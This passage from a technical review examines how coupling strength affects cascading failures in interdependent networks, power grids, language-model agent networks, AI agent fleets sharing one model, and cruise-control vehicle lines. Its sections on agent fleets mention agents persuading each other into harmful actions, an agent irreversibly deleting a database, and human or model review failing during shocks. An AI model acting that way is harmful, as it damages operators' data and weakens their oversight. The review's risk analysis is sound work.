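Few real systems are this tightly paired, since some power stations can run without the communication network. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) therefore made only a share of the nodes in each network depend on the other network. This share is the coupling strength in their model.

The table shows results from their equations for two random networks, A and B, with four links per node. Every node in B depends on a partner in A, while the share of nodes in A that depend on B varies.

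| Share of A that needs B | Share of A removed when B collapses | How B's working share reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | Abruptly |
| 20.8% | 54% | Boundary between abrupt and gradual |
| 0% | 60% | Gradually |

Weaker dependency thus lets the system withstand a larger trigger, and below the critical value of 20.8% the system collapses gradually rather than abruptly. A gradual decline gives operators some warning, whereas an abrupt collapse starts while much of the system still works. Failures still pass back and forth between the networks during a gradual collapse, so it is still a cascade.

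The boundary of 20.8% depends on how the links are arranged. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaced the random networks with two square grids, in which links join only nearby nodes. The critical coupling in these grids is zero, so even a small amount of dependency makes the collapse abrupt. A single grid holds together as long as at least 59.3% of its nodes remain, but two fully dependent grids need 82.6%. This is worrying for infrastructure such as power lines and roads, whose links are often short.

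*Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) found that in networks with strong hubs, the largest connected group of working nodes can drop suddenly in size and then shrink smoothly to zero, so a gradual final stage doesn't rule out an earlier sudden drop.

Dependency can also be weak at every node rather than strong at a few. *Systemic risk in multiplex networks with asymmetric coupling and threshold feedback* (Burkholz, Leduc and colleagues, 2015) models firms with a core business and a riskier subsidiary. The core businesses form one network layer and the subsidiaries another, and failures spread within each layer by Watts's threshold rule. If a firm's core business fails, its subsidiary fails too. If only the subsidiary fails, the core business's threshold falls by a chosen fraction, called the coupling strength. At 0, the subsidiary's failure has no effect on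 the core business, and at 1 it causes the core business to fail.

In the main example, firms have five links per layer on average, and core thresholds vary around 0.3. Almost no core businesses fail without the coupling. But when the coupling strength exceeds about 0.2, failures among subsidiaries can bring down nearly every core business. A full numerical calculation gives a critical coupling strength of 0.18, and a simpler approximation gives 0.204.

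Watts's idea of vulnerable nodes explains why such a small change matters. If every core threshold is exactly 0.3, one failed neighbour is enough to bring down a firm with up to three neighbours. If all the subsidiaries then fail, a coupling strength of 0.2 lowers core thresholds to 0.24, and firms with four neighbours also become vulnerable. A coupling strength of one third lowers thresholds to 0.2, which adds firms with five neighbours. The average number of onward links per link, calculated with Watts's formula, rises from 0.20 to 0.62 and then to 1.33. Because this last value is above 1, a single failure can now start a global cascade. The thresholds in the model vary, and some are low enough for this to happen at a coupling strength of about 0.2.

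Crossing the critical value doesn't guarantee a collapse. When subsidiary thresholds were close to 0.6, Burkholz and colleagues found no large cascades at any coupling strength, because there were too few subsidiary failures to weaken the core. They also merged the layers into one network by adding each firm's links and thresholds. The separate layers were safer than the merged network under weak coupling, but riskier for most settings under stronger coupling. In those riskier settings, an estimate based on the merged network would have understated the risk.

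### Links that absorb load

A link to another system can also help by taking away excess load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a sandpile model, in which grains of load fall on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which can make its neighbours topple. Each moving grain has a small chance of disappearing, so load doesn't build up forever.

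Researchers built two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links within its own network. Each node also had a chance of receiving one link to the other network, and this chance is the coupling strength. They measured how often a single cascade caused more than 1,000 topplings in one of the networks.

Raising the chance that a node links to the other network from 0.1% to about 7.5% made these large cascades 70% rarer, but adding more links beyond that made them more common again. When there are few links, the second network mostly absorbs the load it receives, because most cascades are small. With more links, load returns to the first network more easily, and the second network's own cascades spill into it. Each new link also raises the capacity of the nodes it connects, so the system stores more load that can later feed a cascade.

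The reproduction number stays at 1 even when changes in coupling greatly alter the risk of large cascades in each network, so it cannot be used to find this optimum. A node with *k* links has a 1-in-*k* chance of toppling when a grain arrives, and it sends out *k* grains if it topples. Each moving grain therefore leads to one more on average, whatever the coupling. At the optimum, each toppling causes an average of about 0.98 further topplings in the same network and 0.02 in the other, which still add up to 1.

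Whether the optimum is attractive depends on whose losses count and on whether small cascades matter as well as large ones. When Brummitt and colleagues added links between the networks, the largest cascades across both networks together grew. This was mainly because the links added capacity, since the largest cascades didn't grow significantly when new links replaced existing ones. Small cascades also became more common with coupling, so an owner who wanted to prevent them would have kept the networks separate.

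When two coupled networks have different numbers of internal links per node, their owners' interests conflict because no single level of coupling minimizes large cascades in both. When nodes had three internal links in one network and four in the other, large cascades were rarest in the first network at a coupling of about 0.05 and in the second at about 0.3.

Brummitt and colleagues found a similar protective effect when they ran a sandpile model on maps of two neighbouring US power grids, which have 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. The largest cascades in a grid were smaller with eight or 16 links than with none. But sand grains don't follow the physical laws of electricity, so this does not show that the real grids should build more connections.

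### Links that carry control signals

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested how much the physics matters. They coupled a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid to a communication network with almost the same layout. They defined coupling strength as the share of grid nodes linked to the communication network. In the main comparison, they triggered cascades by making 5% of the nodes fail at random, and each result came from 1,000 such triggers.

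One version used the paired-network rules of Buldyrev and colleagues. As expected, the system was most robust with no coupling and became less robust as coupling increased. The other versions calculated how electricity flows through the grid after each failure, and overloaded lines disconnected after a delay that depended on the overload.

The communication network also had a job in these versions. Every simulated minute, a control centre collected measurements from the nodes it could reach. It then calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloads, and sent out the commands. Korkali and colleagues compared three assumptions about what happens when a part fails:

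- In the ideal version, communication nodes have backup power and keep working during a blackout.
- In the non-ideal version, a communication node may fail when its area loses power. If half the local demand is disconnected, it fails with probability 0.5.
- In the vulnerable version, the generators and customers at a grid node also fail immediately when the connected communication node does.

More coupling made the grid more likely to keep serving at least half its demand in the first two versions and less likely in the third. The non-ideal version is the most informative because coupling still helped even though failures could travel both ways. The control centre stopped overloads before they spread, and this benefit outweighed the risk of losing some communication nodes. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a link between the networks can only pass on failure, so removing links can't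 do harm.

Korkali and colleagues compared five network layouts and found that square grids were consistently the most fragile and networks with hubs the most robust, with or without realistic power flows. The simpler topological model could therefore predict which layouts were safer, even though it gave the wrong sign for the effect of coupling.

The physical versions, however, assume favourable conditions for control. The control centre finds the best response from correct measurements, and the model as described includes no hostile commands. The centre acts once a minute, whereas delay in a feedback loop can turn a helpful correction into a harmful one. The results support adding communication links to a grid with reliable backup power and sound controls, but they are of little use for assessing a controller that an attacker can take over.

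### Accuracy against error control among language-model agents

Links between language-model agents also let them compare answers and correct each other's mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) combines this benefit and the risk of spreading errors in one calculation.

The model follows one false claim that agents could check. An agent either has not received the claim, has received it but not repeated it, is repeating it as true, or has rejected it. An agent can reject the claim before passing it on or correct itself later, but it can also lose the correction and become susceptible again.

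When all agents and links are alike, the growth factor early in the cascade is

*q* × τ × λ

Here *q* is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim, reduced if some agents have already verified the facts. τ measures how strongly an adopting agent exposes a neighbour over a single link before correcting itself. As before, λ is the spectral radius. A new error tends to grow when the product *q*τλ exceeds 1.

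To model accuracy, Niu and colleagues assume that each agent takes one majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and that every answer has the same independent chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, adding neighbours never makes the vote less accurate, so each agent needs a minimum number of links to reach a target accuracy.

Meeting one requirement then makes the other harder to meet. If every agent has at least *k* two-way links, the spectral radius is at least *k*, so the growth factor is at least *q* × τ × *k*. If *q* × τ × *k* is 1 or more at the minimum *k* for accuracy, no arrangement of links can meet both requirements. If it is below 1, the safest network that is still accurate enough is a connected one in which every agent has exactly the minimum number of links, provided such a network exists.

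In one worked case, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and reaching the target of 90% takes at least 16 neighbours per agent. If every agent has the same number of links and the exposure per link is 0.12, the usable range of neighbours per agent depends on how readily agents adopt a false claim.

| Chance of adopting the claim (*q*) | Links per agent at which the growth factor reaches 1 | Usable number of links |
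|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | None |

At a coupling strength of one sixth, even the complete network is below the limit that error control sets on links, because no agent can have more than 31 neighbours. At two thirds, accuracy requires more links than error control allows, and rearranging the links can't fix this. Better checking by each agent would widen the range of link counts that meets both requirements. Niu and colleagues chose all these inputs for illustration.

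They also simulated the spread among 32 agents, with 500 runs for each of 42 settings. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim. For *q* = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 links per agent (growth factor 0.64) and 19.6% of runs with 30 links per agent (growth factor 1.20). Outbreaks were therefore less common when the growth factor was below 1, but they still occurred.

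#### A fixed communication budget

The upper limit on links disappears if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to share among its recipients, because each added link weakens the others just enough to cancel its effect. Suppose an agent has 1.8 units of exposure to share. With two recipients, each receives 0.9, and with 18, each receives 0.1. If a recipient adopts with probability 1/3 per unit of exposure, the agent causes an average of 0.6 further adoptions early in the cascade in both cases.

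Niu and colleagues prove that the growth factor then equals *q* times the total budget for any arrangement of links, including one-way links, as long as every agent has at least one recipient. This condition excludes the ten-program chain from the previous section, because its last program has no recipient.

The arrangement can still affect cascade size. In their simulations with *q* = 2/3 and this budget, the growth factor was always 1.2, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% across different numbers of links. Whether a denser network of agents is riskier depends on whether agents send more in total when they gain recipients. An agent that sends every message in full to all its neighbours probably behaves more like the fixed-exposure model than the fixed-budget one.

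#### The experiment with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues then ran an experiment with six copies of grok-4.3, a language model from xAI. They connected each copy to two others in a ring, to four in a denser network, and to all five in a complete network. The copies answered 36 invented questions with two possible answers each, and the researchers planted a wrong answer at one copy each time.

Every other agent had a private source with the correct answer and a stated reliability, which was 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90 across the six positions. Wrong reports from neighbours always had a stated reliability of 0.80. Each agent answered once, when the false claim first reached it. The main outcome was how many immediate neighbours of the first agent adopted the false answer. For 12 of the questions, the researchers also let the cascade run to its end.

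| Neighbours per agent | Average first-round adoptions (36 questions) | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted (12 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

More links led to more first-round adoptions because the false claim reached more agents, though each agent was no more likely to accept it. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the stated reliabilities exactly. It accepted the neighbour's report when its own source was rated 0.74 or 0.78, answered that it was unsure at 0.80, and otherwise kept the correct answer. Two of the six reliability levels in the design lead to adoption, so one third of exposed neighbours adopt the claim, and the average number of first-round adoptions is the number of neighbours divided by three.

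Full cascades level off for a similar reason. In the complete network, the false claim reaches every other agent in the first round, so everyone who would accept it does. The network with four neighbours per agent already reached the same total for each of the 12 questions, so more links could not increase it.

The experiment therefore confirms that the model can follow a simple rule about sources, but it doesn't estimate how often agents spontaneously believe each other's mistakes. It used one model, six agents and invented questions. The three networks also differed in path length and number of short loops, as well as in links per agent. Niu and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

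The experiment also didn't measure whether extra links improved accuracy, so it can't show that an intermediate number of links is best. That conclusion depends on agents answering independently. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case 16 neighbours would provide much less information than 16 independent opinions.

### Which kind of coupling each result varies

Much of the disagreement comes from using "coupling strength" for different quantities. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (2011) separates dependency links, where one node needs another to work, from connectivity links, which join nodes that can work without each other. *Percolation on interacting networks with feedback-dependency links* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2013) varied both in one model. Stronger dependency made the collapse abrupt, while more connectivity links between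 the networks made the system more robust at every strength of dependency. An index that counted all links between the networks would add two quantities with opposite effects.

The other results vary further quantities:

| Work | What increases when coupling increases | Effect on cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Parshani and colleagues | Share of nodes that need a partner in the other network | Smaller triggers cause collapse, which becomes abrupt above a critical share |
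| Burkholz and colleagues | How far a subsidiary's failure lowers its core business's threshold | Little effect below about 0.2, possible total collapse above it |
| Brummitt and colleagues | Share of nodes with a link that can carry load to the other network | Large cascades in one network become rarer, then more common |
| Korkali and colleagues | Share of grid nodes that exchange measurements and commands with a control centre | Robustness rises, unless losing communication also disables the grid node |
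| Niu and colleagues | Number of agents that receive each agent's messages | Early spread grows if exposure per link is fixed, but not if each sender's total is fixed |

Buldyrev and colleagues studied the extreme case of the first row, in which every node needs a partner. Perrow's tight coupling doesn't fit in the table because it concerns time, slack and substitutes across a whole system. The closest match to it in the table is dependency without a backup, which is also the condition that made coupling harmful in the Polish grid model.

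Knowing exactly how strongly systems are coupled may not be enough to predict whether more coupling will make cascades larger or smaller. The ideal and vulnerable versions of the Polish grid had the same share of nodes with communication links, but more links helped the ideal version and harmed the vulnerable one. A modeller also has to know what each link does while both ends work, and what happens to one end when the other fails.

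## Shared components and simultaneous failure

Two trading programs with no contact can make the same bad trade because they read the same faulty price feed. Robots in two separate warehouses can stop at the same moment because the same supplier updated both. The shared component behind such a common shock can be a model, a supplier, an update channel or a data source. It is easy to miss on a map of the couplings between systems, because neither system can affect the other.

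### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the file caused a memory error that crashed Windows, and it was live for 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million affected devices. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but hospitals and airlines had major disruptions.

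In the CrowdStrike outage, computers crashed because each had received the same faulty file, not because the failure spread from one to another. The company's tool for checking such files had a flaw that let this one through. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that Linux and macOS systems don't use the file, so they kept working. A second Windows server running CrowdStrike's Falcon software would have been a poor backup during the outage, however reliable it was on other days.

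Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already loaded it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors (installed copies of Falcon) online was more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The 97% and 99% figures include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they don't show how quickly the 8.5 million affected devices recovered.

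### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, one agent fails per day. If the failures are independent, ten or more agents fail on the same day about once in 13 million days.

Now suppose that half of each agent's 1% chance of failure comes from a shock that hits all 100 agents. The average is still one failure per period. But the shock arrives once in 200 periods and brings down every agent, so ten or more agents fail together about 65,000 times as often as they would if failures were independent. The other 199 periods look safer than before, with about one failure every two periods.

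Spare copies are also worth much less. If a job needs only one working agent, it stops only when every copy fails:

| Copies | Chance that all fail, independent failures | Chance that all fail, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.5025% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.50001% |

If a shared shock can disable every copy at once, adding a second copy halves the risk of total failure, but adding a third barely reduces it further. That risk remains at least 0.5% however many copies are added.

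A larger fleet gives little protection against the shared shock. In the worst 1% of periods, an average of 52% of agents fail in a fleet of 100, and 50% in a fleet of 10,000. When failures are independent, the averages are 4.4% and 1.3%.

The company may not be able to see any of this in its own records. Someone who watches the 100 agents for 100 periods has a 61% chance of never seeing the shock. An observer who misses it would probably conclude that the agents fail independently and are about twice as reliable as they are.

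### A floor that fleet size does not lower

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) generalize this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. They model a fleet of agents built on one foundation model, a large AI model that many products share. Part of each agent's loss comes from its own faults, and part comes from a common shock, such as a bad model update.

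In a very large fleet, the agents' own faults average out to a steady loss per agent, μ. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the shock occurs. Let *p* be its probability, *M* the loss per agent that it adds, and *t* the share of worst cases that Average Value-at-Risk covers. If *p* is no larger than *t*, the shock accounts for a fraction *p*/*t* of those worst cases, and the average loss per agent in them is

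*Mp*/*t* + μ

The ordinary average loss is only *Mp* + μ. Neither formula contains the number of agents, so adding agents can't lower the tail loss below this floor. For the company above, *p* is 0.5% and *t* is 1%. The shock adds failures among only 99.5% of the agents because the other 0.5% would have failed anyway. The floor is therefore 0.995 × 0.5 + 0.005, or about 50% of the fleet.

In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the floor is 0.75 and the ordinary average is 0.18. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. This confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence about real agents, because they chose every parameter for illustration.

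Pooling can still reduce the buffer needed per agent before the floor becomes the limit. In a separate simulation of customer-service agents, one agent alone needed a buffer of $2,245 to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256, each agent needed $153 if the agents were independent and $782 if they shared a model. Sharing a model therefore eliminated about 30% of the savings from pooling.

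### The contagion threshold

Nagaraj and Lee also model failures spreading through a random network. Their threshold is a special case of the spectral one. The average number of links per agent, multiplied by the chance that a failure crosses a link, must stay below 1. When this product is 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. If the operator splits the fleet into four sealed segments, an outbreak from a single trigger reaches only 20%, but an attacker who triggers failures in all four segments at once can still reach 80%.

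Isolating the segments technically may not be enough, because agents can also persuade each other to take harmful actions. Suppose technical links alone give a value of 0.8, below the threshold, and persuasion adds 0.4. The total of 1.2 allows outbreaks that reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the two values assumes that an agent persuaded to act can also pass on the technical failure. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the relevant value is the larger of the two, 0.8, and the fleet stays below the threshold.

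Agents that share no component can still suffer losses together. In another version of the model, every agent runs on a different underlying model, but all copy their peers more closely under stress. In the example, stress occurs in 3% of periods and raises the average loss per agent from 0.17 to 0.38. Since stress affects the whole fleet at once, these losses don't average out across agents. Nagaraj and Lee call the link between stress and copying a conjecture and suggest testing it by giving agents conflicting evidence or less time.

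### Whether review and recovery can lower the floor

Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm cannot be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, only two measures reduce the shared part of the tail loss. One is prevention, which removes an agent's ability to take the action. The other is severing the common exposure, so that the shock reaches fewer agents.

In their example, each action causes one unit of harm. An agent takes it with probability 1% normally and 50% during a shock, and the shock has a probability of 3%. In the worst 5% of cases, the average harm per agent is then

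0.01 + 0.49 × *g* × (1 − *c*) × 0.03/0.05

where *g* is the share of the fleet exposed to the shock and *c* is the strength of prevention. With the whole fleet exposed and no prevention, this comes to 0.304. Halving the exposed share lowers it to 0.157, and so does prevention at half strength.

The formula leaves out review by a person or another program because the model assumes, rather than shows, that review comes too late to help. Nagaraj and Lee concede that if review can block an irreversible action, their single-agent result weakens in proportion. If the same discount applies to the fleet, a check that stopped 90% of these actions in time would lower the fleet's figure from 0.304 to about 0.03.

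Review may not work as well during a shock as on a normal day. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the agent it checks could have the same fault, and human reviewers could face hundreds of cases at once. In the customer-service simulation, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, but it examines a smaller share of them when many occur at once. With review as the only safeguard, about 660 irreversible events per million sessions still occurred.

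Part of the claim also depends on how prevention is distinguished from review. In a hospital example, Nagaraj and Lee count mandatory human approval of high-risk decisions as prevention, although approval is also a form of review. They count releasing an update in stages as reducing the exposed share. But a staged release also depends on detection, because it protects the remaining agents only if someone notices the fault and stops the release. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines that crashed, and withdrawn it after the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

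For harm that people can undo, recovery lowers *M*, and the floor falls with it. Adding more agents still would not lower the remaining loss. The paper's abstract describes the shared risk as one that can't be removed by detection or reversed. Its preface limits this to harm that is both shared and irreversible, and only that narrower claim follows from the model.

### What several models would buy

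An operator can reduce the common exposure by dividing the fleet among several models. Suppose the fleet is very large, each model has its own independent 0.5% chance of a shock per period, and agents' own faults are as before. The calculation gives:

| Models in the fleet | Chance that at least a tenth of agents fail | Average share failing in the worst 1% of periods | Average share failing in the worst 0.1% of periods |
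|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 12% | 21% |

With two models instead of one, large failures are half the size but twice as common. Average Value-at-Risk, a common risk measure, falls by about half at the 0.1% level but does not improve at the 1% level, where these two effects cancel out. The second model would still greatly benefit an operator that can survive losing half its agents but not all of them.

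These figures assume that different models fail independently. No one has measured how often deployed models suffer shocks together, but researchers have compared the mistakes that models make on tests.

### Different language models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

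Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Switching to more accurate models may therefore reduce mistakes while making the remaining ones more alike.

Random choice is a weak standard of comparison, because some questions have one wrong answer that models are especially likely to choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing how often a pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. This helps identify pairs that are unusually alike. For an operator, though, a mistake that every model makes is still a shared failure.

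Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models can outvote a strong one even when their errors are independent, but this alone is unlikely to explain the result, because 15 independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote.

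*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. With that correlation, if the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, whereas averaging three independent forecasts would reduce it by 67%. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster, human or model, wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from different questions, so the comparison is only rough.

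Kim and colleagues also simulated job applications. Each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but with the language models about 20% received none. The employers had no contact, and many used different models, yet they often rejected the same people.

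A second model is also a less reliable checker when it makes the same errors as the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader marked shared mistakes as correct and overrated models that were less accurate than itself. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the grader's own company.

These tests all measure wrong answers to fixed questions, not outages, bad updates or attacks, so none of the percentages can serve as the probability of a common shock. They do show that buying from two companies doesn't guarantee independent judgement.

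### Banks that rely on the same AI vendors

In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) uses the term "algorithmic coupling" for AI-driven decisions that move together across banks because the banks use similar systems. In his formula, ordinary influences such as interest rates produce a baseline correlation between two banks' decisions. If both banks have adopted generative AI, the correlation rises with the overlap between their vendors.

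Kikuchi then studied 809 US financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that the banking system is becoming coupled in this way, because banks earned more when similar banks adopted AI. He counted a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mentioned generative AI. He treated two banks as connected if they were of similar size or had nearby headquarters, not if they used the same vendor, so the results don't measure how often banks with a common vendor fail together. He also suggests that the banks may simply have learned from each other.

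Vendor overlap may be hard for even the banks to measure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from Microsoft, describes a supply chain in which major cloud providers sell ready-made AI that other companies adapt and resell. For commercial reasons, suppliers often keep what they know about the risks to themselves. Two banks could buy from different software companies without knowing that both products run on the same model.

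Nagaraj and Lee propose that each operator keep a register of the models, prompts, tools and credentials that its agents share. A bank could use its register to find common exposures within its own fleet, but a supervisor would have to combine the registers of many banks to find exposures they have in common.

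## Delayed feedback among vehicles and robots

In most of the models so far, a node either works or has failed. Among cars and robots, disturbances can also cascade without any part breaking. Each machine measures the others, a little late and with some error, and corrects itself. If the corrections overshoot, a small deviation at one machine leads to a larger one at the next.

### A line of cars

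Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen gap behind the car in front by adjusting its speed. Suppose the first car in a line brakes slightly. The second responds a moment later, when it is already too close, so it may have to slow down more than the first car did to restore the gap. If every car slows down more than the one ahead of it, a slight slowdown at the front can force a car further back to stop.

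A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass down the line, and string unstable if some grow. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026) traces the idea to early work by Chu, which Darbha and Hedrick later formalised for automated cars. The paper extends the idea to steering errors, which can also grow from car to car.

If each car multiplies a speed change by a gain *G*, the change at the *i*-th follower is *G*ⁱ times the original, as in *Traffic Wave Properties for Automated Vehicles During Traffic Oscillations via Analytical Approximations* (2024). When *G* is above 1, the change grows from car to car, much as an outbreak grows when its reproduction number is above 1. But the gain depends on how fast the speed changes, so a line of cars can damp quick changes and amplify slow ones.

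Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a condition for string stability under one basic controller. The controller aims for a fixed time gap, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the speed, and takes some adjustment time to approach its target speed. A line of cars is string stable if the time gap is at least twice the adjustment time. A single car behind a steady leader settles down for any positive time gap and adjustment time, so testing one car can't reveal string instability.

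For example, suppose both times are one second. If the leader speeds up and slows down about once every nine seconds, each follower's speed swings 15% more than that of the car ahead, and the tenth follower's swings are 4.2 times the leader's. If the leader's cycle lasts a minute, the swings grow by about half a percent per car. With a gap of two seconds, the swings don't grow, however long the leader's cycle is.

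Human driving can be close to the boundary between damping and amplifying disturbances. *NOVA* (2026) fitted a driving rule to recorded traffic and found that the rule amplifies only cycles longer than about 39 seconds. A 90-second cycle grows by 0.65% per car, or 14% over 20 cars.

### Tests of commercial cruise control

The best-known road test is in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019). The researchers tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a leader that changed speed on a set schedule. The researchers couldn't inspect the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting.

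They then lined up seven identical cars with ACC behind a leader driving at 50 mph. The leader slowed by 6 mph, and each follower braked harder than the one before. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its ACC, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed grew by an average of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so it understated the instability.

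The delay in the cars' sensors doesn't fully explain these results. In the fitted model, a car accelerates by *k*₁ times its gap error plus *k*₂ times the speed difference to the car ahead. Without any sensor delay, the general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give for string stability becomes

*T*(*k*₁*T* + 2*k*₂) ≥ 2

where *T* is the time gap. For the 14 combinations of car and setting, the left side is only between 0.30 and 0.89. The cars simply respond too gently for the gaps they keep. Korbmacher and colleagues suggest a reason, which is that manufacturers favour comfort and smooth driving for the individual car.

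In an earlier test of one 2015 electric car, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found that a moderately long line of string-unstable cars could still damp some disturbances instead of amplifying them (*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, 2019).

Most other tests in the review by Korbmacher and colleagues had similar results. In a 2019 test of seven ACC cars over almost 500 km on public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. But an analysis of several experiments found that long time gaps promoted string stability, and in a 2018 experiment, one controlled car with a large gap smoothed the traffic of 21 cars on a circular track. Automation can therefore smooth traffic if its settings account for the effect on the cars behind.

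Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, analysed 25 people driving in single file on a highway in Hefei, China, and found no stop-and-go wave. They had no large set of recordings of cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC) in traffic, so they compared the drivers indirectly, with a line of ACC cars simulated using a model from Gunter's group. Six bands of slow traffic formed and intensified in the simulation. In one scenario, both fleets averaged about 28 km/h, but the simulated ACC cars were nearly stationary 36% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the human drivers.

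The size of this contrast is doubtful. Over the whole run, the simulated cars' root-mean-square acceleration was 6.2 metres per second squared, close to emergency braking. Human drivers don't always damp disturbances either. In an experiment reviewed by Korbmacher and colleagues, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a jam with no outside cause. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their ACC results come from one calibrated system and a single lane, and shouldn't be read as predictions for all commercial ACC.

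Cars that exchange data by radio can respond to more than the car directly ahead. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) used four experimental vehicles, each following the two ahead of it, with settings that met the paper's test for string stability. Four vehicles are too few to show how a long line would behave.

Some designers let overshoots grow along a line of vehicles in exchange for shorter gaps. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) keeps connected cars a small fixed distance apart, although their overshoots are expected to grow along the line. It simulates 30 vehicles to find where the overshoots reach physical or safety limits, which determine how long a line can be.

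### Robots that agree on a meeting time

A car with ordinary ACC responds only to the car ahead, so disturbances travel in one direction. In a team of robots, information usually flows both ways, and a robot's correction can come back to it through its neighbours. Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) study this in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, using a team that must agree on a time to meet.

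Each agent *i* has an estimate *x*ᵢ of the meeting time and keeps moving it towards its neighbours' estimates. The rule is

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *k*ᵢⱼ [*x*ⱼ(*t* − τ) − *x*ᵢ(*t* − τ)] + noise

where τ is the delay. An agent compares its neighbours' old estimates with its own estimate from the same moment. The gain *k*ᵢⱼ is the coupling strength in this model. It sets how fast an agent moves for a given disagreement. The noise pushes each agent's estimate up and down at random, independently of the others.

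An agent fails when its estimate differs from the group's current average by more than a tolerance *c*. The model assumes that corrections stay proportional to the disagreement however large it gets, that noise is Gaussian, and that every link has the same delay and works equally in both directions. It therefore leaves out motor limits, lost messages, and the one-way links of ordinary ACC.

#### The Laplacian and the delay limit

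Like the adjacency matrix, the Laplacian is a table of links with one row and one column for each agent. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of that agent's links. Every other entry is minus the strength of the link between the row's agent and the column's agent, or zero if they aren't linked. In the star of four agents from the first section, with every link of strength 1, the coordinator's row is 3, −1, −1, −1, and the first worker's row is −1, 1, 0, 0.

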